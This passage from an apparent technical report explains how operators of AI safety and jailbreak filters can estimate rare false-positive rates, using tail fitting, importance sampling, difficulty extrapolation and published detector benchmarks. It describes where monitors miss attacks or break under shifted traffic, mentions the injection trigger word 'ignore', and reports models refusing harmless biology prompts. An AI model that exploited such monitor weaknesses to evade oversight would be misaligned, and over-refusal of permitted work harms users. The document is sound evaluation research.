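Gruffaz and colleagues set the threshold by adding a margin to the score of the highest-scoring negative in the sample. They first test whether the highest-scoring attack scores significantly higher than that negative. If it doesn't, no threshold above the negatives would be useful, so the filter flags nothing.

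Otherwise the method tests whether ξ is 0 or negative. For a negative ξ, it estimates the limit at which benign scores stop and puts the threshold there. For a ξ of 0, it uses

margin = −β × ln(1 − Q)

Here β is the average amount by which the K highest scores exceed the (K+1)th highest, where K is roughly the square root of the sample size. The operator chooses the confidence level Q. One rule of thumb is Q = 1 − 1/(K ln K), which is about 0.95 for 100 cases.

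For the invented on-topic stratum, K is about 45, β would be near 0.8, and the rule of thumb gives a Q of 0.994 and a margin of 4.1. If the highest on-topic score is 4.7, the threshold is 8.8. With ξ = 0, the filter would then flag an on-topic negative about once every 50 days, far less often than the target of once a day. A Q of about 0.7 would come closer to the target. But the highest score in a sample varies by chance, here with a standard deviation of about 1, and the threshold varies with it. The theory works equally well with a lower-ranked score, but Gruffaz and colleagues used the highest because they preferred conservative thresholds.

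Gruffaz and colleagues assume a light tail (ξ ≤ 0) because a heavy tail might require a margin so wide that the classifier would separate nothing. This reason is practical and doesn't make heavy tails less likely. Their proof that the error rate falls below 1/n also requires the generalized Pareto curve to become accurate quickly as u rises. Log-normal data, for example, don't meet this condition. The researchers describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario.

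In simulations with ξ at or near 0, a Q of at least 0.9 kept the error rate within 1/(n ln n) for samples of 25, 100 and 500. For 100 cases, that limit is about 0.2%. The team then compared its method with others on four real datasets, covering card fraud, corruption risk among Brazilian officials, and two kinds of cancer screening. None involves a safety filter, but the versions that use one score per case are the most similar to one. In the table, the scarce class stands in for hard negatives and the common class for attacks. The numbers are averages per test set.

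| Threshold rule | Corruption: errors on about 86 scarce cases | Corruption: common cases caught | Card fraud: errors on about 98 scarce cases | Card fraud: common cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm | 0.5 | 783 (1.3%) | 0.7 | 12,196 (21%) |
| Margin, Q = 0.1 | 0.3 | 771 (1.3%) | 0.2 | 4,919 (8.7%) |
| Margin, Q = 0.95 | 0.0 | 150 (0.2%) | 0.2 | 4,038 (7.1%) |

The margin reduces errors on the scarce class, but at these thresholds the classifier catches less than a tenth of the common class. A safety filter that caught so few attacks would be of little use. Applying the margin to several features at once worked better on the corruption data, with 0.1 errors and 957 cases caught. An operator with several scores for each exchange could try this.

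These tests can't confirm error rates below 1/n either. The corruption data contain 428 scarce cases. By the rule of three, even zero errors on them would show only that the error rate is below about 0.7%, which is higher than 1/428 (0.23%).

This method is especially vulnerable to wrong labels, because a single high-scoring attack labelled as benign can set the threshold. Gruffaz and colleagues tried replacing the highest score with a high quantile, which is less sensitive to such mistakes, but this caused more errors on clean data.

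### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

A stronger assumption is that ξ is exactly 0 on some suitable scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made this assumption to forecast how often a language model would do something harmful when far more people used it than had tested it. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model would show a given behaviour, such as revealing how to make a dangerous chemical. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit.

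If ξ is 0, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution of the highest score in a large sample when ξ is 0. An operator could do the same with a filter's benign scores.

One of their forecasts is the direct counterpart of an FPR. They estimated the share of queries whose probability of producing a revealing keyword exceeded a fixed threshold, in cases where none of the test queries did. A language model had written up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological substances.

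| Test queries | Typical error, Gumbel-tail line | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | factor of 7 | factor of 2,000 |
| 1,000 | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |

The log-normal comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the ordinary queries largely determine its upper tail. Its very large errors are good evidence for modelling the tail separately. The Gumbel-tail forecasts are much better, but an error of a factor of six is still large for an operator with a budget. If the forecast FPR is 0.01%, the true rate could easily be 0.06% or 0.002%.

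Much of that error came from which test queries happened to be chosen. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many test sets of the same size, the typical error fell to a factor of about 2.4. An operator with only one calibration set can't average forecasts this way. Ten times as many queries barely improved the individual forecasts, because each forecast still used only ten scores. Even when ξ is known to be 0, the best estimate of the scale has a standard error of about 32% with ten exceedances, compared with 10% with 100.

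The researchers also used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability that would appear among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. An operator who underestimated the highest benign scores in this way would set the threshold too low and exceed the FPR budget.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for query volumes up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't cover changes in the kinds of queries a classifier receives.

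### A test with 100 million negatives

Image search provides a much larger test of a fitted tail. A search model compares a query photo with every image in a collection and ideally gives the correct match the highest score. Benchmark designers make the task harder by adding unrelated images, called *distractors*. The share of distractors that outscore the correct match is equivalent to an FPR, with the distractors as negatives and the match's score as the threshold.

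Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Web Scale on a Budget*, estimated this share from a 5% sample of up to 100 million distractors. For each query, they kept the 4,000 highest scores in the sample and fitted a generalized Pareto curve to roughly the top 200. They used the count when at least five sampled distractors outscored the correct match, and the fitted curve otherwise. They capped ξ at 0 because a positive ξ would imply that scores could exceed 1, the maximum for their similarity score.

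They then combined the estimates into mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the correct matches rank near the top. On the ILIAS benchmark, the true values for five search models ranged from 0.154 to 0.266 with all 100 million distractors. The fitted tails predicted these values with an average error of 0.005. Counting alone overestimated them by 0.057 on average, because it assigns a share of zero to any match that no sampled distractor outscored. The team kept the same settings for two other benchmarks, where the average errors were 0.005 and 0.008.

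The individual estimates were far less accurate than the averages, in which high and low errors cancelled out over roughly 6,000 correct matches. For matches outscored by fewer than one in five million distractors, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true shares was only about 0.4. A filter's operator fits one tail and sets one threshold, so there are no other errors to cancel out its own. In 20% to 31% of the fits, depending on the model, the estimated upper limit lay below the correct match's score. The fitted curve then gave a share of zero, which would lead an operator to expect no false flags.

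The size of the original sample also mattered, even though every fit used about 200 exceedances. For one of the models, the error in the predicted precision was 0.005 with 50,000 distractors, 0.09 with 10,000, and 0.15 with 5,000. The top 200 scores are the highest 0.4% of 50,000 but the highest 4% of 5,000, and the highest 4% may be too close to the ordinary scores to show how the far tail behaves. The invented fit uses the highest 5%, but it extrapolates much less far than Meivar and Avidan did.

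### Testing the assumption about the tail

The three methods above either fix ξ at 0 or limit it to 0 or less. Zhou's experiments show how easily data can appear to contradict or support such an assumption by accident. Zhou had four open-weight language models each complete 30,000 prompts, and scored the completions with Detoxify, a classifier that outputs a probability of toxicity. The experiments tested whether tail shape distinguishes models that are equally toxic on average and in the worst tenth of their completions. They don't set thresholds, but an error in ξ that spoils such a comparison would also misplace a threshold.

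Zhou fixed five checks before the main runs. Two of them establish that the models in a pair have nearly the same mean and nearly the same average over the worst tenth. The other three concern the fit, and an operator could use them too:

- There are at least 500 exceedances, or more if the sample-size formula below requires it.
- The Anderson–Darling test, which compares the exceedances with the fitted curve, does not reject the curve at the 5% level.
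- The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when u moves up or down by two percentage points of the data.

If a pair of models passes all five, Zhou accepts a difference in tail shape only when it exceeds 0.10 and the two 95% intervals don't overlap. No pair met these conditions.

A pilot study shows why the number of exceedances matters. It compared one model with a version of itself that had random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts each, both versions had 100 exceedances, as many as the invented operator has, and the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The goodness-of-fit test accepted every curve in the pilot, so it did not flag the unreliable estimates. On the invented service, raising ξ from 0 to 0.28 at the same scale would raise the threshold for a 0.01% FPR from 4.97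 to 13.4 above u.

Zhou's sample-size formula gives the number of exceedances needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in ξ, at the usual 5% significance level:

exceedances per group ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (difference in ξ)²

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per group (ξ near 0) | Prompts per group, if 5% exceed u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
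| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These numbers are minimums. In Zhou's simulations, the stricter rule about intervals and differences reached an 80% success rate only when the differences were about 1.5 times as large. Comparing a single estimate with a fixed value such as 0 takes half as many exceedances, but telling a ξ of 0 from one of 0.1 would still take about 785 exceedances, or about 15,700 on-topic negatives.

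The scale of the scores can make a tail look heavy when it isn't. When Zhou fitted curves to Detoxify's raw probabilities, the four estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, and the goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four curves. At a higher level u, the estimate for one model dropped to −1.01 because many of its most toxic completions scored just below 1. On the logit scale, which has no ceiling, the estimates at that higher level were between −0.18 and 0, and all four curves passed the test.

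Many safety filters also output probabilities, so their operators should fit tails to logits. A positive ξ fitted to probabilities could put the threshold above 1, and the filter would then never flag anything. However, Meivar and Avidan could justify their cap on ξ because their scores had an upper limit, and that justification doesn't apply to logits, which have none. Zhou's results make a ξ near 0 plausible for logits from one toxicity classifier, but operators of other filters would have to check ξ for their own logits.

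The choice of u can also cause errors. Zhou tried five levels on the logit scale, and at one of them two models seemed to differ in ξ by 0.139, with intervals that didn't overlap. No pair seemed to differ in this way at the other four levels. The apparent difference failed the stability check because one model's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at neighbouring levels. An operator who tried several levels and kept the one with the lowest threshold could make the same mistake without noticing. Choosing the level, scale and sample size in advance reduces that risk.

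Removing the upper limit on scores doesn't always make the curve fit. Zhou also scored the completions by how improbable they were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for every model and every level tried. The highest scores came from a mixture of program code, web-page boilerplate and odd instructions, which had little in common with ordinary completions. Mixed benign traffic could produce a similar tail, which is a reason to fit each stratum separately.

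By these standards the invented operator shouldn't use its fit, because 100 exceedances are too few. Reaching 500 would take 10,000 on-topic negatives, a day's on-topic traffic. If the estimate of ξ were still 0 and the scale still 0.8, the threshold for a 0.01% FPR would lie between about 3.8 and 6.6 above u. Without extrapolation, the same 10,000 cases would support a guarantee that the FPR is at most about 0.03%. The operator would have to decide whether the lower FPR justifies relying on a fitted curve and missing more attacks with a higher threshold.

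### Searching for rare false positives

Instead of extrapolating from typical cases, an operator can look for the rare ones directly and correct for having done so. *Importance sampling* draws cases from a different source, in which the rare event is more common, and gives each case a weight:

weight = probability of the case in real traffic / probability of the case in the new source

The sum of the flagged cases' weights, divided by the total number of cases drawn, estimates the FPR in real traffic. Suppose 1% of the invented on-topic requests mention a toxin, and the operator draws 1,000 requests from a source where half do. Each request that mentions a toxin has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the filter flags ten requests, all of which mention a toxin, the estimated FPR is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.02%. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would probably contain no flags. The stratified estimate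 of the overall FPR uses the same kind of weighting.

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark for such methods. The task was to estimate how often random input would make a language model with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

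Two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates. They changed the input tokens to raise the model's score for the target token, much as an automated attack searches for a jailbreak. The simplest alternative fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The log-normal curve in the forecasting study also did poorly.

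But the comparison relied on an adjustment that an operator couldn't make. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero because it found no input that produced the target token. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark with a measure that handles zeros. Without the rescaling, importance sampling frequently estimated zero for the rarest tokens. An operator who trusted such an estimate would conclude that the filter never flags benign requests.

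Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For a filter it would work as follows:

1. Score 1,000 benign requests and find the score that the highest 10% exceed.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Make random changes to the copies, accepting only versions that stay above that score and choosing among them so that common kinds of request remain common.
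4. Find the score that the highest 10% of the new set exceed, and repeat.

After four rounds, about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%, of benign requests would exceed the level reached. Each round needs only enough cases to estimate a 10% share, but the random changes require many extra runs of the filter.

Parulekar and Liu change the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text, rather than the text itself, because small random steps are easier to make with numbers than with words. Their method's estimates were closer to the true values on average than those of the best earlier activation-based method, which tended to overestimate. But the new method's errors varied more from token to token.

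The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting performed best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tended to overestimate performed best. An operator with a strict FPR budget might prefer an overestimate, because the resulting threshold is too high, which keeps the FPR within budget but misses more attacks.

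### Why the search needs a source of realistic requests

Both techniques require a distribution of benign requests that the operator can sample from. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each request in real traffic, or at least how much more common the request is in the new source than in real traffic. Splitting requires a way to generate new variants in realistic proportions. Wu and Hilton could meet these conditions because they defined their inputs as random tokens with known frequencies. No one can specify the probability that a vaccine researcher will phrase a question in a particular way, and 12 logged adversarial negatives don't supply the probabilities or the variants.

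Methods that work with activations don't need exact text probabilities, but they still need a realistic distribution. Parulekar and Liu had to fit a curve to the activations of sampled inputs, and they traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. A filter's operator would also need enough real benign requests to fit such a curve, and the original problem is that hard benign cases are scarce.

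Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define more realistic inputs. A language model can generate benign biology questions and compute the probability of each, so the operator could calculate the weights. The resulting FPR would be for the questions this model generates. If real researchers ask about growing a virus ten times as often as the topic comes up in the generated questions, or write much longer messages, the estimate could be badly wrong however many questions the operator generates.

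A search for high-scoring requests also tends to find harmful ones. Each round of splitting keeps the requests that the filter scores highest, and random changes can turn a harmless question about a toxin into a harmful one. Someone therefore has to check that the remaining requests are still benign. A language model could do this cheaply, but it is most likely to make mistakes on borderline requests, which are the ones the search collects.

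## Extrapolating from easier to harder benign cases

The invented adversarial stratum has too few cases for tail fitting. To predict its FPR from the other strata, the operator has to estimate how the whole score distribution moves as benign requests get harder.

### A line through the measured strata

The simplest method is regression on difficulty:

1. Give each stratum a number for its difficulty, such as 1 to 4.
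2. Convert each measured FPR to the logit scale, so that no prediction can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.
3. Fit a line or curve to the well-measured strata.
4. Extend it to the next level and convert the result back to a rate.

At threshold 2, the everyday, on-topic and hard strata (levels 1 to 3) have FPRs of 0.02%, 1% and 12%, or logits of −8.52, −4.60 and −1.99. The best-fitting straight line rises by 3.26 per level and reaches 1.49 at level 4, an FPR of 82%. But the logits rise by 3.92 at the first step and only 2.60 at the second. A quadratic curve continues that slowdown and predicts a logit of −0.71 at level 4, an FPR of 33%.

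Sampling error in the three measured rates gives a 95% interval of 65% to 91% for the line and 6% to 80% for the quadratic. Each interval assumes that its curve has the right form. The three strata barely help choose between the two curves, because a bend this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the true relationship were straight.

The filter flagged 5 of the 12 real cases, or 42%, with an interval of 15% to 72%. If the true rate were 82%, the chance of five or fewer flags would be only 0.2%. Even allowing for the line's own sampling error, the gap between 82% and 42% is about 2.5 standard errors, so the straight line with evenly spaced levels is probably wrong. Distinguishing 33% from 42% would take about 220 cases, but 12 are enough to show that threshold 2 exceeds a 10% cap on the adversarial stratum, because the interval's lower limit is 15%. The choice of curve matters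 much less for the overall FPR, since the difference between 82% and 33% is 49 false flags a day, out of about 448.

### The spacing between levels

The prediction of 82% assumes that adversarial cases are as far beyond hard ones as hard ones are beyond on-topic ones. Moving the adversarial stratum along the same line gives very different answers:

| Position of adversarial stratum (hard = 3) | Predicted FPR at threshold 2 (invented) |
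|---|---|
| 3.25 | 28% |
| 3.5 | 46% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 99% |

The operator therefore needs a numerical measure of difficulty, chosen before it sees the filter's results. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts how long tasks take people from how well AI models do on them. As a baseline, it scores each task by the logit of the models' success rate. The operator could similarly score each stratum by the logit of the rate at which other filters flag it. Suppose other filters flag 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 25% of the four strata. On the logit scale, the gap between the last two strata is then about a third as large as the gap between the first two, and extrapolating along a straight line gives an adversarial FPR of 36%. However, the 25% comes from the same 12 cases, so the adversarial stratum's difficulty score is uncertain too.

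Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty case by case. For a filter, the usual formula would be

logit of the chance of a flag = a × (θ − b)

where θ is the filter's general tendency to flag, b is how strong that tendency must be before the case has an even chance of a flag, and a is how sharply the case separates lenient filters from strict ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this model to whether language models respond safely. It rejects the simpler version with a single value of a, because safety test items differ too much in how sharply they separate models.

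A single difficulty scale may also be too simple. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They needed three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) to explain most of the differences between the language models. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. They found that false positives depended mainly on whether a benign prompt was structured like an attack, and that the collection the prompt came from had a smaller, separate effect.

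An operator that adds test cases over time also needs some fixed reference cases, or it can't tell whether the cases have become harder or the filter has become stricter. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) fixed its scale using the 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages.

Random errors in the difficulty measure flatten the fitted slope. If the invented line were a quarter too shallow, it would predict 46% instead of 82%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) checks for this flattening in its study of AI performance on work tasks. Difficulty labels may be especially noisy when they come from the model that generates the test cases. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) found that difficulty labels assigned during the generation of computer tasks barely tracked how often AI models passed the tasks.

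### How the scores move

A regression on the FPR at one threshold ignores most of the information in the scores. The operator can instead estimate the centre m and spread s of each stratum's scores, then predict both for the harder stratum. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, then at a threshold t

logit FPR = (m − t)/s

The FPRs at two thresholds are enough to solve for m and s. For example, *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested a simple prompt-injection detector on 2,386 benign security documents that quote or discuss attacks. The detector flagged 51.9% at threshold 0 and 12.3% at threshold 2, which gives a centre m of about 0.07 and a spread s of about 0.98.

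Applied to the invented filter's flags at thresholds 2 and 3, the same calculation gives:

| Stratum (invented) | Centre | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | −4.1 | 0.72 |
| On-topic | −1.8 | 0.83 |
| Hard | −0.1 | 1.05 |
| Adversarial, predicted by straight lines | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| Adversarial, from the 12 cases | 1.6 | 1.31 |

The predicted centre and spread imply an adversarial FPR of 51% at threshold 2 and 31% at threshold 3, compared with 42% and 25% on the 12 cases. This method still uses straight lines and evenly spaced levels. It predicts 51% instead of 82% because it accounts for the growing spread, which makes the FPR less sensitive to each shift in the centre.

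The everyday estimates depend on four flags at threshold 2 and one at threshold 3. Fitting the curve to all 20,000 everyday scores would reduce the sampling error, but the ordinary exchanges would then determine the fit, as they did in the inaccurate log-normal forecasts of rare model behaviour. Fitting it to several thresholds in the upper part of each stratum is a reasonable compromise.

Changing only the wording of requests can shift a classifier's whole distribution of scores. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four text filters on 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. At the least blunt level, the filters' AUROC against ordinary benign prompts was between 0.70 and 0.96, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 at the other two. Since the requests were harmful, these results don't show how the scores of benign requests would shift.

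### Borrowing from better-measured strata

A hierarchical model combines the regression with whatever cases the sparse stratum has. It assumes that each stratum deviates from the line by a random amount u:

logit FPR = a + b × difficulty + u

The standard deviation of u is τ. The model's estimate for the sparse stratum is approximately a weighted average:

estimated logit = w × (logit from its own cases) + (1 − w) × (logit from the line)

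w = V_line / (V_line + V_cases)

V_cases is the sampling variance of the stratum's own logit, about 1/(np(1 − p)), or 0.34 for the 12 adversarial cases. V_line, the variance of the line's prediction error, is about 0.20 + 3.3τ² for the invented strata, because the three easier strata also deviate from the true line and tilt the fitted one.

The combined estimate of the adversarial FPR is 62% if τ is 0.25, 53% if τ is 0.5, and 46% if τ is 1, which is close to the rate in the 12 cases. The bend in the three easier strata suggests a τ of about 0.45. But that estimate comes from a single number, and the bend could be part of a regular curve rather than a random deviation.

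Statistical agencies use the same kind of weighting, called small-area estimation, to estimate poverty and other measures in districts where a survey reached few households. It usually reduces the average error across districts, but it can make the estimate for an unusual district worse by pulling it towards the others. An agency may have hundreds of districts from which to estimate τ, while the invented operator has three or four strata. The operator could make the method more useful by splitting its hard and adversarial cases into many small groups, for example by attack template and topic.

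Other models' results are less reliable for estimating the FPR itself. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave language models biology prompts and modelled how refusals varied. On the logit scale, the variance was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts. A model whose tendency to refuse was one standard deviation above average therefore had about five times the average model's odds of refusing the same prompt. An operator may be able to use other models' refusals to rank cases by difficulty, but shouldn't assume that its own filter has a similar FPR.

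### A lower bound from the order alone

The operator can avoid the spacing problem by assuming only that the FPR never falls as difficulty rises. The adversarial FPR at threshold 2 must then be at least the hard stratum's 12%, or 7.8% at the lower end of its interval. The assumption gives no upper limit below 100%.

This bound can rule out a threshold but can't show that one is safe. For a 10% cap on the hard stratum, the umbrella algorithm gave a threshold slightly below 3. The same cap on the adversarial stratum would need a threshold at least that high, but the assumption doesn't determine how much higher.

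Even this weak assumption can fail. Weidener and colleagues matched each prompt about a harmless human protein with one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, keeping the task the same. Across all models, the refusal rate was 20.0% for the human protein prompts and 33.6% for the pathogen prompts, but GPT-5.5's rate fell from 57.9% to 51.9%. Smaller reversals may be due to chance. In *SelfGrader* (2026), the jailbreak detector GradientCuff flagged 13.91% of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions but 12.40% of OR-Bench's supposedly harder prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that another detector, JBShield-D, flagged one of 805 AlpacaEval prompts and none of 1,000 from OR-Bench, while Llama Guard's FPR rose from 1.37% to 2.20%.

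### Hiding a stratum and predicting it

The most direct way to check an extrapolation is to hide the hardest well-measured stratum, predict its FPR from the easier ones, and compare the prediction with the measured rate. The operator should hide the entire stratum, because hiding only some of its cases would test interpolation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same distinction when predicting AI performance. It tests interpolation on new items from tasks the predictor has seen, and extrapolation on items from tasks it hasn't.

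On the invented service, a straight line through the everyday and on-topic logits predicts that the filter will flag 34% of hard cases. The measured rate is 12%, so the predicted odds are 3.7 times the measured odds. The model of centres and spreads predicts 17%.

The quadratic needs three strata to fit, so this check can't test it. In effect, the quadratic assumes that the line's prediction will be off by the same factor again. A line through the on-topic and hard logits predicts an adversarial FPR of 65%, and dividing the odds by that factor, 3.7, gives the quadratic's 33%.

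No published study seems to have run this check on a safety classifier's benign strata, but some published error rates allow a rough version. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, 339 benign prompts containing words common in prompt-injection attacks, such as "ignore". A third of the prompts have one such word, a third two and a third three. Lek and colleagues later ran eight filters on the same prompts. The table shows six detectors from the two studies, with predictions from a straight line through the logits for one and two trigger words.

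| Detector | FPR, one word | FPR, two words | Three words, predicted | Three words, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 14.2% | 37% | 21% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 79% | 54% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 15% | 11% |
| Llama-2-chat | 17.7% | 20.4% | 23% | 33% |
| InjecGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 13% | 19% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 5% | 20% |

The line overestimated the rate for three detectors and underestimated it for the other three. Most of these errors could be due to chance, because each rate comes from only 113 prompts. GPT-4o's prediction of 37%, for example, has a 95% interval of about 13% to 70%, so this check would detect only a very large error. ProtectAIv2's prediction was off by about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance.

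For some filters, the operator couldn't fit a line because an FPR of zero has no logit. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard flagged none of the prompts with one or two trigger words, then flagged one to three of the prompts with three trigger words. The zeros at both easier levels don't show how steeply the FPR will rise.

The order of the levels was more reliable. None of Lek and colleagues' eight filters had a lower FPR at a higher level. Three of the nine detectors that Li and Liu tested did, but the difference was at most three prompts out of 113. However, the levels differ in the type of query as well as the number of trigger words. Common everyday queries fall from 58 of the prompts with one trigger word to 19 of those with three, while technical queries rise from 16 to 41.

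RefusalBench allows a longer extrapolation. Weidener and colleagues ranked eight kinds of protein-design task in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer. Four Claude models refused between 10.1% and 100% of the harmless prompts, depending on the kind of task, and the refusal rates broadly followed the ranking (Kendall's rank correlation 0.71). A straight line fitted to the logits of the refusal rates for the six lowest-ranked kinds of task predicts rates of 53% and 60% for the top two, but the measured rates were 84% and 100%.

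These are probably the published data closest to a test on a safety filter. Nearly all the Claude refusals cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think that a filter with a few standard refusal messages produced them. But each kind of task had only three to nine harmless prompts, so a few unusual prompts could account for much of the error.

### How regularly errors rise with difficulty

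In image classification, harder datasets tend to have higher error rates, but the relationship is loose. In *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024) computed a difficulty score for each of 19 image datasets without training a full classifier on them. The score's correlation with the logarithm of the best published error rate was 0.64, or 0.78 without one outlier. Even the higher figure leaves about 40% of the variation in log error rate unexplained.

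Difficulty also depends on what a classifier has learned. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) measured an image's hardness by how late in training a classifier settled on a label for it, and found that harder images were misclassified more often. With a classifier trained on a different dataset, many of the same images' hardness values changed, and few images still counted as easy. A difficulty scale built for one safety classifier may therefore not suit its replacement.

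Difficulty for language models is easier to predict on familiar tasks than on new ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicted the difficulty of tasks from 17 benchmarks without running any models on them. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with actual difficulty when the training data included similar tasks, but they transferred only to a limited extent to an unseen benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated each task on 18 scales and reports high predictive power on new tasks and benchmarks. An operator could similarly rate topic, wording and attack form separately, though fitting each extra scale would require more strata.

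More than one curve can fit the available data well, so a good fit doesn't settle which one to extend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) modelled AI agents' success as a logistic function of the logarithm of how long each task takes people. The fit was fairly good, apart from a jump between two sets of tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that an exponential curve also fits those data well, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that the logistic curve needs an extra parameter for each model. The exponential curve fit human success rates poorly. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

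Engineers make a similar extrapolation in accelerated life testing, with more justification. They run parts at high temperatures so that they fail quickly, then use a formula to predict how long the parts will last in normal use. When one chemical process causes the failures, a known law relates its speed to temperature. The predictions can be badly wrong when heat causes a kind of failure that wouldn't occur in normal use. For safety filters, no such law relates difficulty to errors, and an attack template may trigger a filter for different reasons than a hard biology question does.

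Some published results confirm that adversarial form makes classification harder but don't show how the error rate changes with difficulty. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used a group of models to judge whether replies to jailbreak prompts were harmful. These replies were harder for both automated judges and trained people to assess than replies to unmodified prompts. The group of models wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies, but an operator couldn't estimate a slope from that single rate.

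### Setting a threshold from the prediction

If the operator still has to set a threshold for a stratum with almost no cases, it should use the upper prediction limit, calculated to include both sampling error and how far the new stratum may fall from the line. It should also repeat the calculation with other reasonable measures of difficulty, such as expert ratings and other filters' flags, and use the highest resulting threshold. If the measures give widely different thresholds, the operator has little basis for a prediction.

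Suppose the invented operator wants an adversarial FPR of at most 10% and has no adversarial cases. The predicted centre of 2.0 and spread of 1.19 put the threshold at about 4.7. With a τ of 0.5, the prediction has a standard error of about 1 on the logit scale, so using a one-sided 95% upper limit raises the threshold to about 6.6.

That margin would make the filter much less useful. The filter catches 90% of attacks at threshold 2 and 78% at threshold 3. If attack scores also follow a logistic distribution, it would catch about 43% at 4.7 and 11% at 6.6. With 200 real adversarial negatives whose scores resembled those of the first 12, the umbrella algorithm would set the threshold near 5.2, where the filter would catch about a third of attacks.

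## Why these estimates fail for content and jailbreak filters

A threshold could still fail in use even if the operator fits the tail correctly, spaces the difficulty levels well and writes realistic test cases. Benign users may write differently from the people who wrote the calibration set, attacks may cluster at particular scores, and some harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones.

### Real users differ from the calibration set

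If real users' benign prompts tend to score higher than the calibration prompts, a filter will exceed its FPR budget, as the Llama-2 detector did on ToxicChat. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect for five jailbreak detectors on four chat models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, flags stretches of text that are improbable under a language model. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly instructions, then applied it to 500 benign ToxicChat prompts.

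| Detector (threshold set for 5% on Dolly) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign, and flags unusual patterns. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% budget. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 exceeded the budget, and the count was the same on WildChat.

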